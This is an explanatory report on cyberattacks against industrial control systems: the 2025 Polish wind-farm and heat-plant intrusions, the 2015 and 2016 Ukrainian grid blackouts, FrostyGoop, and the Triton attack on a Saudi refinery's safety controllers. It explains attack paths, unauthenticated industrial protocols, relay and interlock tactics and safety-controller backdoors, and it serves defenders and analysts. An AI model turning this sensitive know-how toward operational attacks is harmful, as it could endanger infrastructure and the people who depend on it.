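Some controllers are directly accessible from the internet. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) summarises a campaign against exposed controllers at critical infrastructure sites in the United States, in which attackers stole project files and sent false data to operators' screens.

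Investigations after an attack provide more detail, but only about the victims. CERT Polska examined at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms that intruders had attacked in December 2025, and found that every one had a VPN reachable from the internet with accounts that didn't require multi-factor authentication. These connections were deliberate, and the owners needed them for maintenance. One wind farm's connection also led to a plant that the farm's owner had no reason to consider.

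### From a wind farm into a heat and power plant

On 29 December 2025, intruders stopped a steam turbine at a Polish combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. They entered through a wind farm, a separate facility on the same private mobile network. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), this was the first known attack to reach industrial controls through a private mobile network.

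The network was a private APN (access point name), a closed data network that runs over ordinary mobile masts and is open only to devices with approved SIM cards. The distribution system operator managed it and used it to communicate with equipment at remote sites. But its settings let any connected device reach any other.

The intruders first got into the wind farm's firewall, which also handled VPN logins. CERT Polska thinks they used their administrator rights on the firewall to obtain a VPN account with access to every segment of the wind farm's network. One segment contained the mobile router that linked the wind farm to the private network.

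The grid operator exchanged data with the wind farm's remote terminal unit, a controller that reports on the substation and receives the operator's commands. The operator required this data to pass over a serial link, a simple cable connection, using an industrial protocol. CERT Polska explains that this makes it harder for an intruder at a substation to attack the operator's own network. The router met the requirement, but it also had an ordinary network port for administration, and the operator had set no rules for that port. The intruders logged in through it and used the router to send their own traffic into the private network.

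Whoever installed the router had replaced its default password, and CERT Polska could not determine how the intruders obtained the new one. The Hacker News (2026) checked the published flaws in the router's software and found none that would have revealed the password to an outsider.

From 18 December, the intruders searched the private network for other devices. At the heat and power plant, they found a controller with a built-in mobile modem that still had its default administrator password. The controller could communicate with the plant's SCADA system and the equipment that ran its main processes, which gave the intruders a way around the plant's main firewall.

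The intruders spent the next week exploring the plant's network. They tried twice, three days apart, to log in to the main firewall from the inside, and failed both times. One of the usernames they tried was linked to a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites. On 21 December they scanned the network for devices. In one part of it they began with the SCADA system's address, which suggests they already knew where it was. On 25 December they connected to three Siemens controllers, probably to prepare for the attack.

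On 29 December, the intruders were active in the plant from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. Plant staff told investigators that the intruders had switched controllers into stop mode and set passwords that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. The turbine and the system that treated water for the plant's processes shut down. The intruders also reset ten network devices and gave them unreachable addresses. They did this so fast that CERT Polska is highly confident they had automated it.

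The attackers could not connect to some of the plant's motor drives because they tried the wrong network port, a mistake CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance. They apparently needed no malware, since, as The Hacker News points out, every destructive step used a function that the equipment supported.

The plant was undergoing maintenance, so staff assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew of similar events elsewhere. Without the other attacks that day, the shutdown might have stayed on record as a contractor's error. Engineers at the Saudi refinery similarly blamed their first shutdown on a mechanical fault.

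The plant's staff began restoring the controllers at about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. But the resets erased the controllers' logs, which even Siemens could not recover.

The intruders also destroyed evidence. They damaged the controller they had entered through so badly that it would no longer start, then reset the wind farm's router and firewall. Investigators at first suspected that someone had accidentally exposed the damaged controller to the internet, but ruled this out before they learned about its SIM card. They reconstructed the route from the mobile operator's logs, network records and a list of logins that survived the router's reset. The movement from one site to the other is therefore inferred from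 matching times, though records from both ends support it.

Neither the wind farm nor the plant ran the network that connected them, so neither could have found the whole route by inspecting its own equipment. The plant could have blocked the route at its end by changing the default password. CERT Polska recommends a setting called client isolation, which prevents devices on a private network from connecting to one another. It also advises plants to trust a private network no more than the internet if they can't check how its operator has configured it.

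Other plants probably have the same problem. CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use private mobile networks and found that settings allowing any device to reach any other were common in Poland, though it gives no percentage. It believes they are also widespread abroad. The Hacker News notes that on 30 July 2026, nine days before CERT Polska published its findings, two US agencies listed private APNs among the isolated designs that water companies should consider. A private APN keeps a controller off the public internet, so the advice is still reasonable if the network's operator also separates the devices on it.

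### The other attacks of 29 December

At the 30 or so wind and solar farms, the intruders disabled remote terminal units by loading corrupted software onto them or deleting their files. The grid operators lost contact with the sites, which kept generating electricity. In two cases the intruders also shut down protection and control relays. CERT Polska concluded that the intruders could have used their access to disrupt generation, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

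On the same day, intruders attacked a manufacturing company and a larger heat and power plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Signs of intrusion at the plant went back to March 2025. The intruders tried to erase its computers with a program that ESET named DynoWiper, but security software blocked it. ESET found that they then changed the program and tried again, and produced a third version less than an hour after the second. That attempt probably failed too.

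### Competing attributions

Investigators agree that the attackers were probably Russian but have linked them to different intelligence agencies. In January 2026, CERT Polska reported that the servers and routers behind the attacks overlapped with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. It also saw similarities to Sandworm's tools but found them too general to show whether Sandworm took part. ESET attributed DynoWiper to Sandworm with medium confidence, partly because it resembled an earlier Sandworm program and the attackers distributed it in a similar way. Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Electrum, its name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

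In July 2026, the UK and EU member states blamed the attack on Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service (UK government, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*). Holyrood (2026) lists Static Tundra and Berserk Bear among Centre 16's other names, so this attribution agrees with CERT Polska's finding. Sandworm belongs to a different agency, the GRU.

Both agencies could have been involved. ESET attributes only the wiping program to Sandworm and suggests that another group may have gained access and then passed it to Sandworm, as happened in Ukraine in 2025. But CERT Polska also linked Static Tundra's equipment to the later stages, including the connections the attackers used to deploy the wiping program. If there was a handover, the two groups must have shared equipment or kept working together.

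The British statement also claims the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska gave a similar figure, but for the larger plant's heat customers, and found no threat to the grid's stability.

According to The Hacker News, none of the January assessments covers the smaller plant, and CERT Polska's August report names no attacker. In July, the European Union accused Centre 16 of sabotaging Polish "combined heating and power plants", and the plural may include the smaller plant. Evidence also connects this plant to the other attacks, because the intruders entered through one of the wind farms and disabled the same kind of network equipment in the same way.

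## The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid

The intruders who stopped the Polish turbine in 2025 used functions that its controllers already supported. Attackers had cut power in Ukraine in a similar way ten years earlier, by sending the grid the same commands its operators send.

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity over long distances, and distribution companies then deliver it to homes and businesses. The lines meet at substations, where large switches called circuit breakers connect and disconnect them. Operators routinely open breakers remotely, for example before a crew repairs a line. Whether this legitimate command does harm depends on who sends it and when.

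On 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by a US government team that travelled to Ukraine. E-ISAC and SANS describe these as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages.

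### Months of preparation

The attack began around March 2015 with emails to office staff. Attached Word and Excel files carried BlackEnergy 3, malware that gives an outsider access to a computer. When someone opened a file, a message prompted them to enable macros (small programs inside the document), which installed the malware. E-ISAC and SANS found no sign that the attackers exploited a software flaw at this stage. The emails were part of a wider campaign against Ukrainian organisations, and the attackers may have decided to cut power only after they saw which networks they had entered.

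Once inside, the attackers collected usernames and passwords, probably by recording keystrokes. They then seem to have stopped relying on the infected computers and logged in as authorised users, which made them harder to spot. They also used the stolen passwords to reach the control networks through VPNs. Nobody appears to have been monitoring those networks for unusual activity.

The attackers still had to learn how to operate the grid. Each of the three companies used a different distribution management system, the software operators use to view the network and switch parts of it on and off. The attackers learned to use all three systems. They also wrote destructive software for a type of communication device in the substations. E-ISAC and SANS are highly confident that the attackers tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

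The attackers' reason for choosing these three companies is unclear, but it may be that all three had automated their networks enough for an operator to open breakers at many substations from one place.

### Opening breakers from the operators' screens

Several people operated the breakers remotely during the attack, according to CISA. Some took over the operators' workstations with remote administration tools already installed on them. Others ran the control software on their own computers and connected through a VPN. The attackers also locked the operators out of their workstations.

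E-ISAC and SANS count at least 27 substations that went offline across the three companies and suspect the true number is higher. Kyivoblenergo alone reported losing 30, so the total must be higher than 27 if its figure is right.

Neither BlackEnergy nor KillDisk, a program that erases computers, could open a breaker, though early reports blamed one or the other for the outage. According to CISA, the attackers could have used any remote-access program in place of BlackEnergy. Removing only the malware would have left them with working passwords and a VPN connection.

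A list of approved programs would not have prevented the outage either. E-ISAC and SANS point out that the attackers used approved administration tools and, in at least one case, their own computer. An intruder could have blacked out a district from an operator's workstation that ran only legitimate programs.

### Slowing the recovery

An operator with a working screen can reclose an opened breaker, so the attackers also damaged the equipment needed for remote recovery.

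Many substation devices communicate over serial cables, and a converter links each cable to the company's network. The attackers overwrote the converters' firmware, or built-in software, which left the converters beyond repair. E-ISAC and SANS call this "blowing the bridges". Operators could then send no commands to those substations, even from a computer the attackers had not touched.

The attackers ran KillDisk on workstations and servers at all three companies. On some machines it destroyed the data they needed to start, and on others it only deleted logs. In at least one case it also wiped the operator display built into a substation's remote terminal unit.

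At one or more companies, the attackers had found the backup power supplies on the network and scheduled them to switch off, which meant the blackout would also affect the company's own offices or server rooms. Thousands of calls flooded the call centre of at least one company during the outage. E-ISAC and SANS first thought the calls were meant to stop customers from telling operators how far the outage had spread, but later thought it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers.

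These measures disabled remote control but left the breakers in working order. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within six hours, using manual controls that E&E News describes as Soviet-era. Kyivoblenergo restored its substations in about three hours. Replacing the damaged electronics took much longer, and all three companies were still operating under constraints when the US team reported two months later.

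E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, since the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. They add that the companies themselves probably rate it as high or critical.

The evidence for this sequence is good but incomplete. CISA's account comes from interviews at six Ukrainian organisations, and the US team could not independently review the technical evidence. The SANS analysts examined malware samples and some logs. They were sceptical at first, because utilities often find unrelated malware after an outage and blame it, but they came to regard the attack as confirmed. They had no recordings of network traffic from the attack, so some details remain uncertain, including how the attackers prepared the backup power supplies. In July 2021, the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

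### The 2016 intrusion

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers opened every breaker at a transmission substation north of Kyiv. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, identifies the substation as Pivnichna and puts the lost load at about 200 megawatts. The blackout lasted about 75 minutes, according to ESET's *Industroyer* (2017).

In *Anatomy of an attack*, Slowik (2018), then an analyst at Dragos, reconstructed the intrusion from logs and recovered files. The attackers may have sent their first phishing emails in January 2016, weeks after the previous blackout, and were in the office network by October at the latest. On 1 December they created two accounts on a server in the control network, gave them privileges and turned off the server's event log, all in about a minute. Slowik infers from the speed that they used a script.

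The attackers did little more until 12 December, when they began working from database servers connected to much of the control network. They tried one administrator password on more than 100 machines, specifying each by name, so they must already have studied the network. Four or five days later, they copied their final software onto computers that could communicate with the substation's equipment.

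Until that point, Slowik writes, the attackers used techniques that a junior security tester would recognise. They relied on stolen passwords, ordinary Windows functions and a publicly available tool for extracting more passwords. He thinks companies could have noticed this activity, but that most lacked the monitoring to do so.

### Commands in the grid's own protocols

The software used in the final stage was new. ESET named it Industroyer, and Dragos calls it CRASHOVERRIDE. In 2015 people had opened the breakers one by one through the operators' software, but Industroyer sent commands directly to the equipment. In March 2016, E-ISAC and SANS had recommended limiting each workstation to one part of the grid, and warned that attackers might respond by bypassing the workstation and issuing control commands directly. There is no evidence that such a restriction prompted the change.

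To control equipment, a program has to use a protocol, an agreed format for messages between machines. Cherepanov (2017), in *Win32/Industroyer*, ESET's technical analysis, found separate modules for four protocols:

- IEC 101, which carries commands to remote terminal units over serial cables
- IEC 104, which carries much the same commands over an ordinary network
- IEC 61850, which connects protection, metering and control devices within a substation
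- OPC DA, which lets control programs from different manufacturers exchange data

At a preset date and time, a launcher started one of the modules, which sent commands to switch breakers. The serial module first shut down the program that normally communicated with the remote terminal unit and took over the connection. It then switched each targeted output off, on and off again. The IEC 104 module could send its commands in an endless loop, so an operator who closed a breaker might have seen it open again. The IEC 61850 module could search the network for suitable devices without having their addresses in advance.

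One or two hours later, the launcher started a program that kept the computer from booting. The program also deleted files that describe how a substation's equipment is set up. Slowik notes that staff could not restore the exact configuration without copies stored elsewhere.

None of the switching commands depended on a software flaw. A device that uses one of these protocols in its basic form checks that a command has the right format and refers to something the device controls. It does not check who sent the command, so any machine that can reach the device can operate it.

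ESET, in a post reprinted by Information Security Buzz, explains that the protocols date from decades ago, when engineers meant industrial systems to be isolated from the outside world. The protocols' designers made the closure assumption that only the utility's own machines would ever be connected. This stopped being true when utilities linked their control networks to their offices, but the protocols stayed the same. A software patch would not have helped, because the devices were working as designed.

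One check in the protocols is the two-step command, which first selects an output and then operates it. This helps prevent a corrupted message or an operator's mistake from switching the wrong breaker, but it doesn't protect against a program that deliberately sends both steps, as Industroyer's modules for IEC 101 and IEC 104 did.

Physical interlocks have a similar weakness. Slowik examined a second Industroyer payload, timed for 20 December, that combined two of the modules. He suggests that the attackers wanted to get around an interlock that prevents equipment from opening while the breaker beside it is closed, because opening the equipment under load could cause an electric arc. One module could open the breaker, which would satisfy the interlock, and the other could then operate the adjoining equipment. The attackers had compiled this payload before the first blackout, so it was not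 an improvised second attempt.

In 2015 the attackers had to stay connected to the network while they switched the breakers. Industroyer automated the switching, and its launcher could act at a set time with no one connected, so in principle the software could work in an air-gapped substation if someone carried it in. In the 2016 Kyiv attack, however, the attackers came in through the network.

Building such software takes far more specialised knowledge than breaking into the network did. Cherepanov thinks it very unlikely that anyone could have written and tested it without access to the kind of equipment it targeted. Each module works only where utilities use its protocol. IEC 61850 is used worldwide, but North American grids mostly use a different protocol in place of IEC 101 and IEC 104, so attackers there would have to write another module.

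ESET and Dragos disagree about the role of the backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access. Cherepanov of ESET describes it as the core from which the attackers controlled all the other components. Slowik of Dragos, who had more data a year later, found that the attackers had installed and started the modules with stolen passwords and ordinary system commands. He concludes that they didn't need the backdoor and may not have used it for the attack. If so, anti-virus software that detected the backdoor would not have prevented the blackout.

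When ESET published its analysis in June 2017, investigators had not confirmed that Industroyer caused the outage. The logs that Slowik later examined provide much stronger evidence that it did, since they record the attackers copying its modules to the relevant machines and setting them to run just before the blackout.

The 2016 outage was shorter than the one in 2015, despite the more advanced software. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that this was partly because the attackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended. It also describes a part of the attack that failed completely.

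### The attempt to disable protective relays

The attackers' files included a tool for disabling Siemens SIPROTEC protective relays. It exploited a flaw that Siemens had fixed in 2015 but many utilities had left unpatched. A relay that received the tool's message would stop working until someone restarted it by hand.

Analysts at first gave this tool little attention. In its 2017 report, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos expected attacks with this software to cause outages of hours or a few days. Slowik discussed the tool in his 2018 paper under the heading "Impeding recovery". He thought disabling SIPROTEC devices might make it harder for operators to regain control, because the devices also help carry commands and data within a substation.

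In 2019 Slowik proposed a more serious purpose. He now argued that the attackers had cut the power as the first step of an attack on the grid's protection, and that they intended the damage to occur when the operators restored power.

The argument depends on the order of events. Greenberg (2019) reports that order in *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, drawing on Dragos's study of the network logs. The attackers first opened all the breakers. About an hour later they disabled the station's computers, so the staff could no longer monitor its digital equipment. They used the relay tool only after that, against four relays.

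While the breakers are open, no current flows, so disabling a relay has no effect until someone restores the power. In Slowik's reading, the attackers expected staff to hurry to the breakers and close them by hand, as crews had done the year before. With their computers down, the staff would not know that the relays had stopped working. If the restored current then rose to a dangerous level, no relay would disconnect the line, a transformer or power line could burn out, and workers nearby could be hurt.

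Dragos estimated that such damage could have extended the outage to "months or longer", according to SecurityWeek. Sergio Caltagirone, then Dragos's director of threat intelligence, told Greenberg that the response ultimately harms the victim.

The relay tool reversed the order of the parts of each network address, so its messages went to the wrong places and never reached the relays. The target addresses were fixed in the program, so the attackers could not correct them during the attack. Slowik found the error in 2018.

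Analysts can tell from the tool's code what it was built to do, and the logs support the order in which the attackers used their tools. The attackers' goal has to be inferred. Dragos calls its own reading the "most-likely intention", and no published plan or message from the attackers confirms it. Slowik's earlier explanation also fits the facts, since losing four relays after losing the computers would have slowed recovery in any case.

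The later explanation better explains why the attackers targeted protective relays. If they had only wanted to keep the substation dark, they could have damaged communication equipment again, as they did in 2015. Protective relays are a more natural target for someone who wants the substation's electrical equipment to fail once power returns. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes the attackers predicted how the operators would behave.

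It is even less certain whether the plan could have worked. Disabling a relay leads to damage only if a dangerous current flows while the relay is down and any backup protection also fails. Greenberg reports that backup relays might have prevented a disaster, and that Dragos could not judge the likely result without a full picture of Ukrenergo's safety systems. Dragos wrote in a paper quoted by SecurityWeek that the attack's efficacy "remains unclear" even if everything had gone as intended.

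Timing was another obstacle. The blackout lasted little more than an hour, and the attackers used the relay tool only after disabling the computers. Greenberg suggests the operators may have restored power before the tool ran. In that case, a working tool would have left the station running with four relays disabled, which is dangerous only if a fault occurs before someone notices.

A 2007 test provides separate evidence that attackers can destroy equipment through a relay. Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands to the relay connected to it. But the researchers made that relay act harmfully, whereas the attackers in Kyiv tried to stop relays from acting, so the test does not show that the Kyiv plan would have succeeded.

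If Slowik is right, the attackers planned to exploit the quick manual restoration that had limited the harm in 2015. Closing a breaker by hand is safe in part because a relay will open it again if something is wrong. An operator who can't tell whether the relays are working has to either prolong the blackout or risk damage.

### Later attacks

Ukraine's national computer emergency team and ESET discovered a successor, Industroyer2, in 2022. The security firm Forescout notes that it used only IEC 104 and had a built-in list of target stations. The original could search for switches to control, but *Industroyer2 IEC-104 Analysis* (Netresec, 2022) found that the new version sent commands directly to particular outputs at particular substations. Its developers must therefore have obtained details of those substations beforehand. The program would be useless against another utility without changes,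 but it also did not need to run conspicuous searches that might have exposed it.

In October 2022, attackers cut power at a Ukrainian substation during a wave of Russian missile strikes. The security firm Mandiant attributed the attack to Sandworm and reported that the attackers had issued commands through the substation's own SCADA software. As in 2015, they used the operators' software to send the commands and did not need a program like Industroyer.

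In January 2024, intruders used the same approach against Lvivteploenergo, a district heating company in the western city of Lviv. They sent its heating controllers legitimate commands in Modbus, another widely used industrial protocol, and residents went without heat in sub-zero temperatures. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) records that the intruders probably got in through a service exposed to the internet.

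Accounts of the scale differ. Dragos reports that the company supplied over 600 apartment buildings and needed almost two days to recover. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* quotes Ukraine's security service as saying more than 600 households, which is far fewer people than live in 600 apartment buildings. Dragos's figure covers all the buildings the company supplied, some of which may have kept their heat.

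Dragos found FrostyGoop, the malware that the attackers probably used, in a public malware repository in April 2024. Industroyer's modules were mostly for electricity equipment, but FrostyGoop uses Modbus, which is also common in factories, water companies and many other plants. Attackers who can reach the controllers at these plants could adapt the same method.

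## Triton and the attack on a safety system

The attackers in Kyiv failed to disable four protective relays in 2016 because their tool sent its messages to the wrong addresses. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi refinery got further and loaded their own code onto the controllers of its safety instrumented system (SIS), which was there to prevent explosions and releases of toxic gas. Stuxnet had also attacked a protection system, but that system protected centrifuges.

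FireEye, a US security firm that the refinery hired, called the intruders' software Triton. Dragos calls it Trisis, and US government analysts call it HatMan.

### Limits, shutdowns and voting

If a furnace's flame goes out while fuel is still flowing, the unburnt gas can explode. When the signal from the SIS's flame sensor falls below a set limit, the safety controller closes a fuel valve, even if the ordinary controller is still running the furnace. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that safety controllers usually operate equipment that prevents the ordinary controls from keeping the process running.

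Designers have to decide what should happen if the safety controller breaks. A fuel valve that needs a constant signal to stay open will close when the controller loses power, which engineers call failing safe. But with this design any broken part can stop the plant, and stopping a refinery is expensive.

The Saudi refinery used Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result in every cycle. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller uses the majority result and takes that processor out of service. This triple redundancy reduces both missed and unnecessary shutdowns.

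If each of the three processors has a probability *p* of giving the wrong answer, and they fail independently, the vote goes wrong only when at least two are wrong at once. The probability of this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. If *p* is one in a thousand, the result is about three in a million, so the vote is over 300 times less likely to be wrong than a single processor.

The calculation doesn't cover a fault in the program, because all three processors run the same one. Suppose a vessel should shut down at a pressure of 100 bar, and someone changes the limit in the program to 200. At 150 bar, all three processors apply the false limit and vote to keep running. Voting only detects a processor that disagrees with the others, so the system finds no fault.

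The safety of the plant therefore depends on who can change the program. Triconex controllers have a physical key switch that restricts this. The controller accepts program changes when the switch is set to "program" but not when it is set to "run". Someone has to stand at the controller to turn the key, so an intruder on the network can't do it. But the switch only helps if engineers turn it back to "run" when they finish their work.

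### From the office network to the safety controllers

E&E News reported that the intruders got into the refinery's office network through a poorly configured firewall. According to a later US indictment, they were there from May 2017. Jeffries and colleagues cite a finding by Mandiant, then a FireEye subsidiary, that the intruders had been in the network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. Both dates can be right only if the indictment leaves out the early part of the intrusion.

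According to the prosecutors' account, summarised in Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the intruders next got into the refinery's historian, a server that stores past measurements from the plant, and read the safety controllers' logs there. They used stolen credentials to log in from the historian to an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. Idaho National Laboratory dates this to about 29 May. It adds that the intruders worked outside normal hours and used the same remote-access tools as the refinery's administrators, which made them harder to notice.

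The intruders installed a backdoor on the workstation and studied how it communicated with the controllers. Some controllers would not have accepted new code until someone turned a key, but others were already in program mode. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers in program mode and that they compromised at least six, so at least six keys must have been wrongly set to program mode.

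Idaho National Laboratory reports that operators at the refinery saw alarms warning that controllers were in program mode but dismissed them, because their procedures only required them to acknowledge the alarms once a day. Staff who see the same warning every day have no reason to treat it differently during an attack.

### The shutdown in June

In early June, the intruders installed an early version of Triton on one controller, which was connected to systems that managed the refinery's burners and recovered sulphur. Within minutes, the controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down. It was a Saturday evening during Ramadan, and only a skeleton crew was on duty.

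The refinery called in Schneider Electric's specialists, who tested the controller on site and took it back to their laboratory but found nothing very unusual. CyberScoop, citing the security contractor Julian Gutmanis, reports that the investigation included a mechanical and engineering analysis but no cybersecurity analysis. According to E&E News, Gutmanis led the response to the second shutdown.

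The malware may also have been erased before the specialists examined the controller. Idaho National Laboratory notes that Triton ran only in the controller's working memory and would disappear if the controller restarted. If the early version worked the same way, disconnecting the controller for laboratory examination would have erased the malware.

The misdiagnosis is understandable, because a safety controller that shuts down a plant for no visible reason looks broken, and no one had publicly reported malware on a safety system before. But the backdoor was still on the engineering workstation, where a security investigation might have found it.

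### The August shutdown and the discovery

After the refinery restarted, the attackers kept working on Triton and installed software on the historian that collected more passwords. *TRITON*, a study by Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano (2018) of the security firm Nozomi Networks, lists the dates on which the attackers compiled some of the malware's components. All are from 3 and 4 August, so the attackers were apparently still making changes on the day of the second shutdown.

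On 4 August, the attackers installed the new version on another controller in program mode and copied it to more controllers. E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems took part of the refinery offline at 7:43 that evening. Idaho National Laboratory gives the same time for both the installation and the shutdown but also says the copying took several hours, so the exact sequence is unclear. Control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor.

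This time the refinery's engineers searched more widely and found unexpected traffic from the office network to the plant's workstations. They called in a team from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which owned 37.5 per cent of the refinery. The team, which included Gutmanis, could not rule out an insider at first, but then found Triton's files and much other malware. Gutmanis recalled a "state of panic" at the plant. The team worried that the intruders had left software that would activate if the intruders lost their connection.

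Triton was easy to overlook even for people who knew the equipment. Its main file had the same name as a genuine Triconex program for reading logs. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers*, Schneider Electric's technicians at first mistook the code for ordinary plant software. Dragos found that no anti-virus program detected it at the time.

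Aramco's specialists could not remove the intruders, so the refinery hired FireEye. The intruders deleted traces of Triton from the engineering workstations. When the refinery's security staff changed passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders altered the phone numbers in the company's contact lists and captured the codes.

The outage ended by 14 August. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at $938,000, which is hard to reconcile with E&E News's figure of more than $9 billion in annual sales, or about $25 million a day. According to the indictment, the intruders got into a file server some weeks later and looked for records of how the refinery had responded to the shutdown. FireEye and Dragos publicly disclosed the malware in December 2017.

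### What Triton could do

Triton let its operators read, replace, start, and stop the programs on a safety controller. It also exploited a previously unknown flaw in some older Triconex controllers to install a backdoor in their memory. Schneider Electric found the flaw soon after Dragos wrote in 2017 that Triton used no such flaw.

Once the backdoor was in place, the intruders could send the controller more code whenever they wanted. Idaho National Laboratory notes that this worked regardless of the position of the key. Keeping the key in "run" could have prevented the infection, but turning it to "run" afterwards would not have shut the intruders out.

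A backdoor does no physical damage. To cause an accident, the attackers would have needed another program written for this refinery, for example to raise a particular limit or keep a particular valve open. No one has recovered such a program, and Di Pinto and colleagues describe the final stage of the attack as missing. Dragos did not receive all of Triton's files and could not determine what effect they would have had on the safety system.

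Di Pinto and colleagues tested whether Triton could have delivered a harmful program. They set up a Triconex controller to supervise a compressor that inflated and deflated a balloon, then used Triton's functions to change the controller's behaviour. The balloon overinflated and burst. The test shows that malware of this kind can make a safety controller damage the process it supervises. Attacking a refinery this way would be much harder, because an attacker would have to know which hazards depend on the SIS and which have other protection. Dragos doubts that anyone could learn this only by spying on the plant's network.

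### What the attackers wanted

Because the last program is missing, investigators have had to infer the attackers' aim from the attackers' actions. In its first analysis, Dragos considered a shutdown the most likely use of such an attack, because it requires far less knowledge than causing an accident. An attacker can stop a plant just by making its safety system behave oddly, since the operators will no longer trust it. Triton's only known physical effects were two shutdowns.

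The attackers did not need Triton to shut down the refinery. eWeek quotes FireEye's argument that they already had a reliable foothold in the ordinary control system and could have developed a way to shut down the plant from there, but they went on to the safety system. Triton was also built to avoid causing a shutdown. MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack* records that if the malware failed, it tried to return the controller to normal operation, and if that didn't work, it overwrote its own program with meaningless data. These features would have been of little use to attackers who wanted to stop the plant, and the August shutdown exposed the intrusion.

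Another possibility is that the attackers meant to remove the plant's protection before they attacked the process itself. The harm would come later, as in Slowik's reading of the Kyiv attack, when someone used the ordinary controls to push a pressure or temperature too high. Soon after the discovery, SANS asked whether Triton was an isolated tool or part of something larger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) similarly alleges that the attackers designed Triton so that the refinery could run unsafely while appearing to run normally. The attackers' access to both the control system and the safety system fits this explanation, but investigators have not published any tool or plan for attacking the process.

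The attackers may also have been preparing for an attack that no one had yet ordered. Sources told E&E News that the intruders meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment, and FireEye called the activity "consistent with a nation state preparing for an attack". Such preparation would explain why they had a backdoor but apparently no program to use with it. Some observers suggest that the refinery was only practice for attacks elsewhere, which would help explain why Russian attackers would choose a Saudi refinery in a year when relations between the two countries were improving.

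The attackers could have been both preparing for a later attack and removing the plant's protection, and these two aims together explain the evidence better than a planned shutdown does. A backdoor in the safety controllers is most useful to someone who wants the option of causing an accident later. It is unknown whether anyone had decided to cause one.

### Did the safety system work?

The refinery's safety system brought the plant to a safe state twice, and no one was hurt. Jeffries and colleagues credit the controller's internal security mechanisms, which Triton failed to bypass. Dragos argued in 2017 that breaching a safety system's security does not necessarily make a plant unsafe, as long as the system fails safe.

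The triple redundancy contributed to this result. In August, a check found that the program code on the three processors did not match. Di Pinto and colleagues report that one processor raised a redundancy alarm, after which all three began a shutdown. The check would not have found a mismatch if the attackers had loaded the same working code into all three processors. Triton had already disabled another check, which compares the controller's built-in software with a stored original.

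Investigators agree that the attackers made a mistake, but they don't know exactly what it was. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to software bugs in Triton. Di Pinto and colleagues could not tell whether the fault came from installing the malware or from another program the attackers then tried to run. They think the second is more likely. If so, a program designed to cause a physical effect may have existed and been lost.

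E&E News describes the August shutdown as a last-gasp effort to prevent a gas release and an explosion, but it also reports that the engineers found nothing wrong with the process. An SIS has to act when the process becomes dangerous, and there was no sign of that on either occasion. The shutdowns show that the controllers reacted safely to faulty code, but not whether infected controllers would have acted if the pressure in a vessel had risen too high.

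The safety system's fail-safe design still made the attack much harder. The attackers had to write code for unusual equipment that would run without any detectable fault, and they failed twice in two months. But the first failure set the attackers back very little, because the refinery treated it as a breakdown and they could revise the malware and try again. A shutdown protects a plant from attackers for longer if someone finds out what caused it.

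Schneider Electric and the investigators emphasise different failures. The company told customers that the flaw affected only a small number of older controllers. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, notes that the malware needs unrestricted access to the safety network. Schneider Electric recommends isolating that network and never leaving a controller in program mode, but the refinery had followed neither recommendation. Andrew Kling, the company's director of cybersecurity, said the attackers had "unlimited resources".

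Gutmanis emphasises the response in June, which he called "a missed opportunity to identify the attackers" and prevent the second outage. According to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), which reports his account, Schneider Electric mistook the first signs of the attack for an equipment failure.

These views are compatible. The refinery's network and key switches explain how the intruders reached the controllers, and the June investigation explains why they could try again. On either view, the plant's safety in August depended on an error by the attackers, which they may since have corrected. ICS-CERT's *HatMan*, the US government's analysis of the malware, warns that a working copy may exist.

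### Attribution and later activity

Iran was an early suspect. It had reason to attack Saudi industry, and investigators found signs that a group linked to its government had probed the refinery's networks. But Iranian groups had little record of breaking into complicated control systems, and FireEye began to find evidence pointing to Russia.

In October 2018, FireEye linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM or CNIIHM), a state-owned research institute in Moscow. FireEye reported that someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about Triton. It also reported that a single user had tested several of the intruders' tools in a malware-testing environment, and that an online nickname hidden in one tool also appeared on a Russian social media site.

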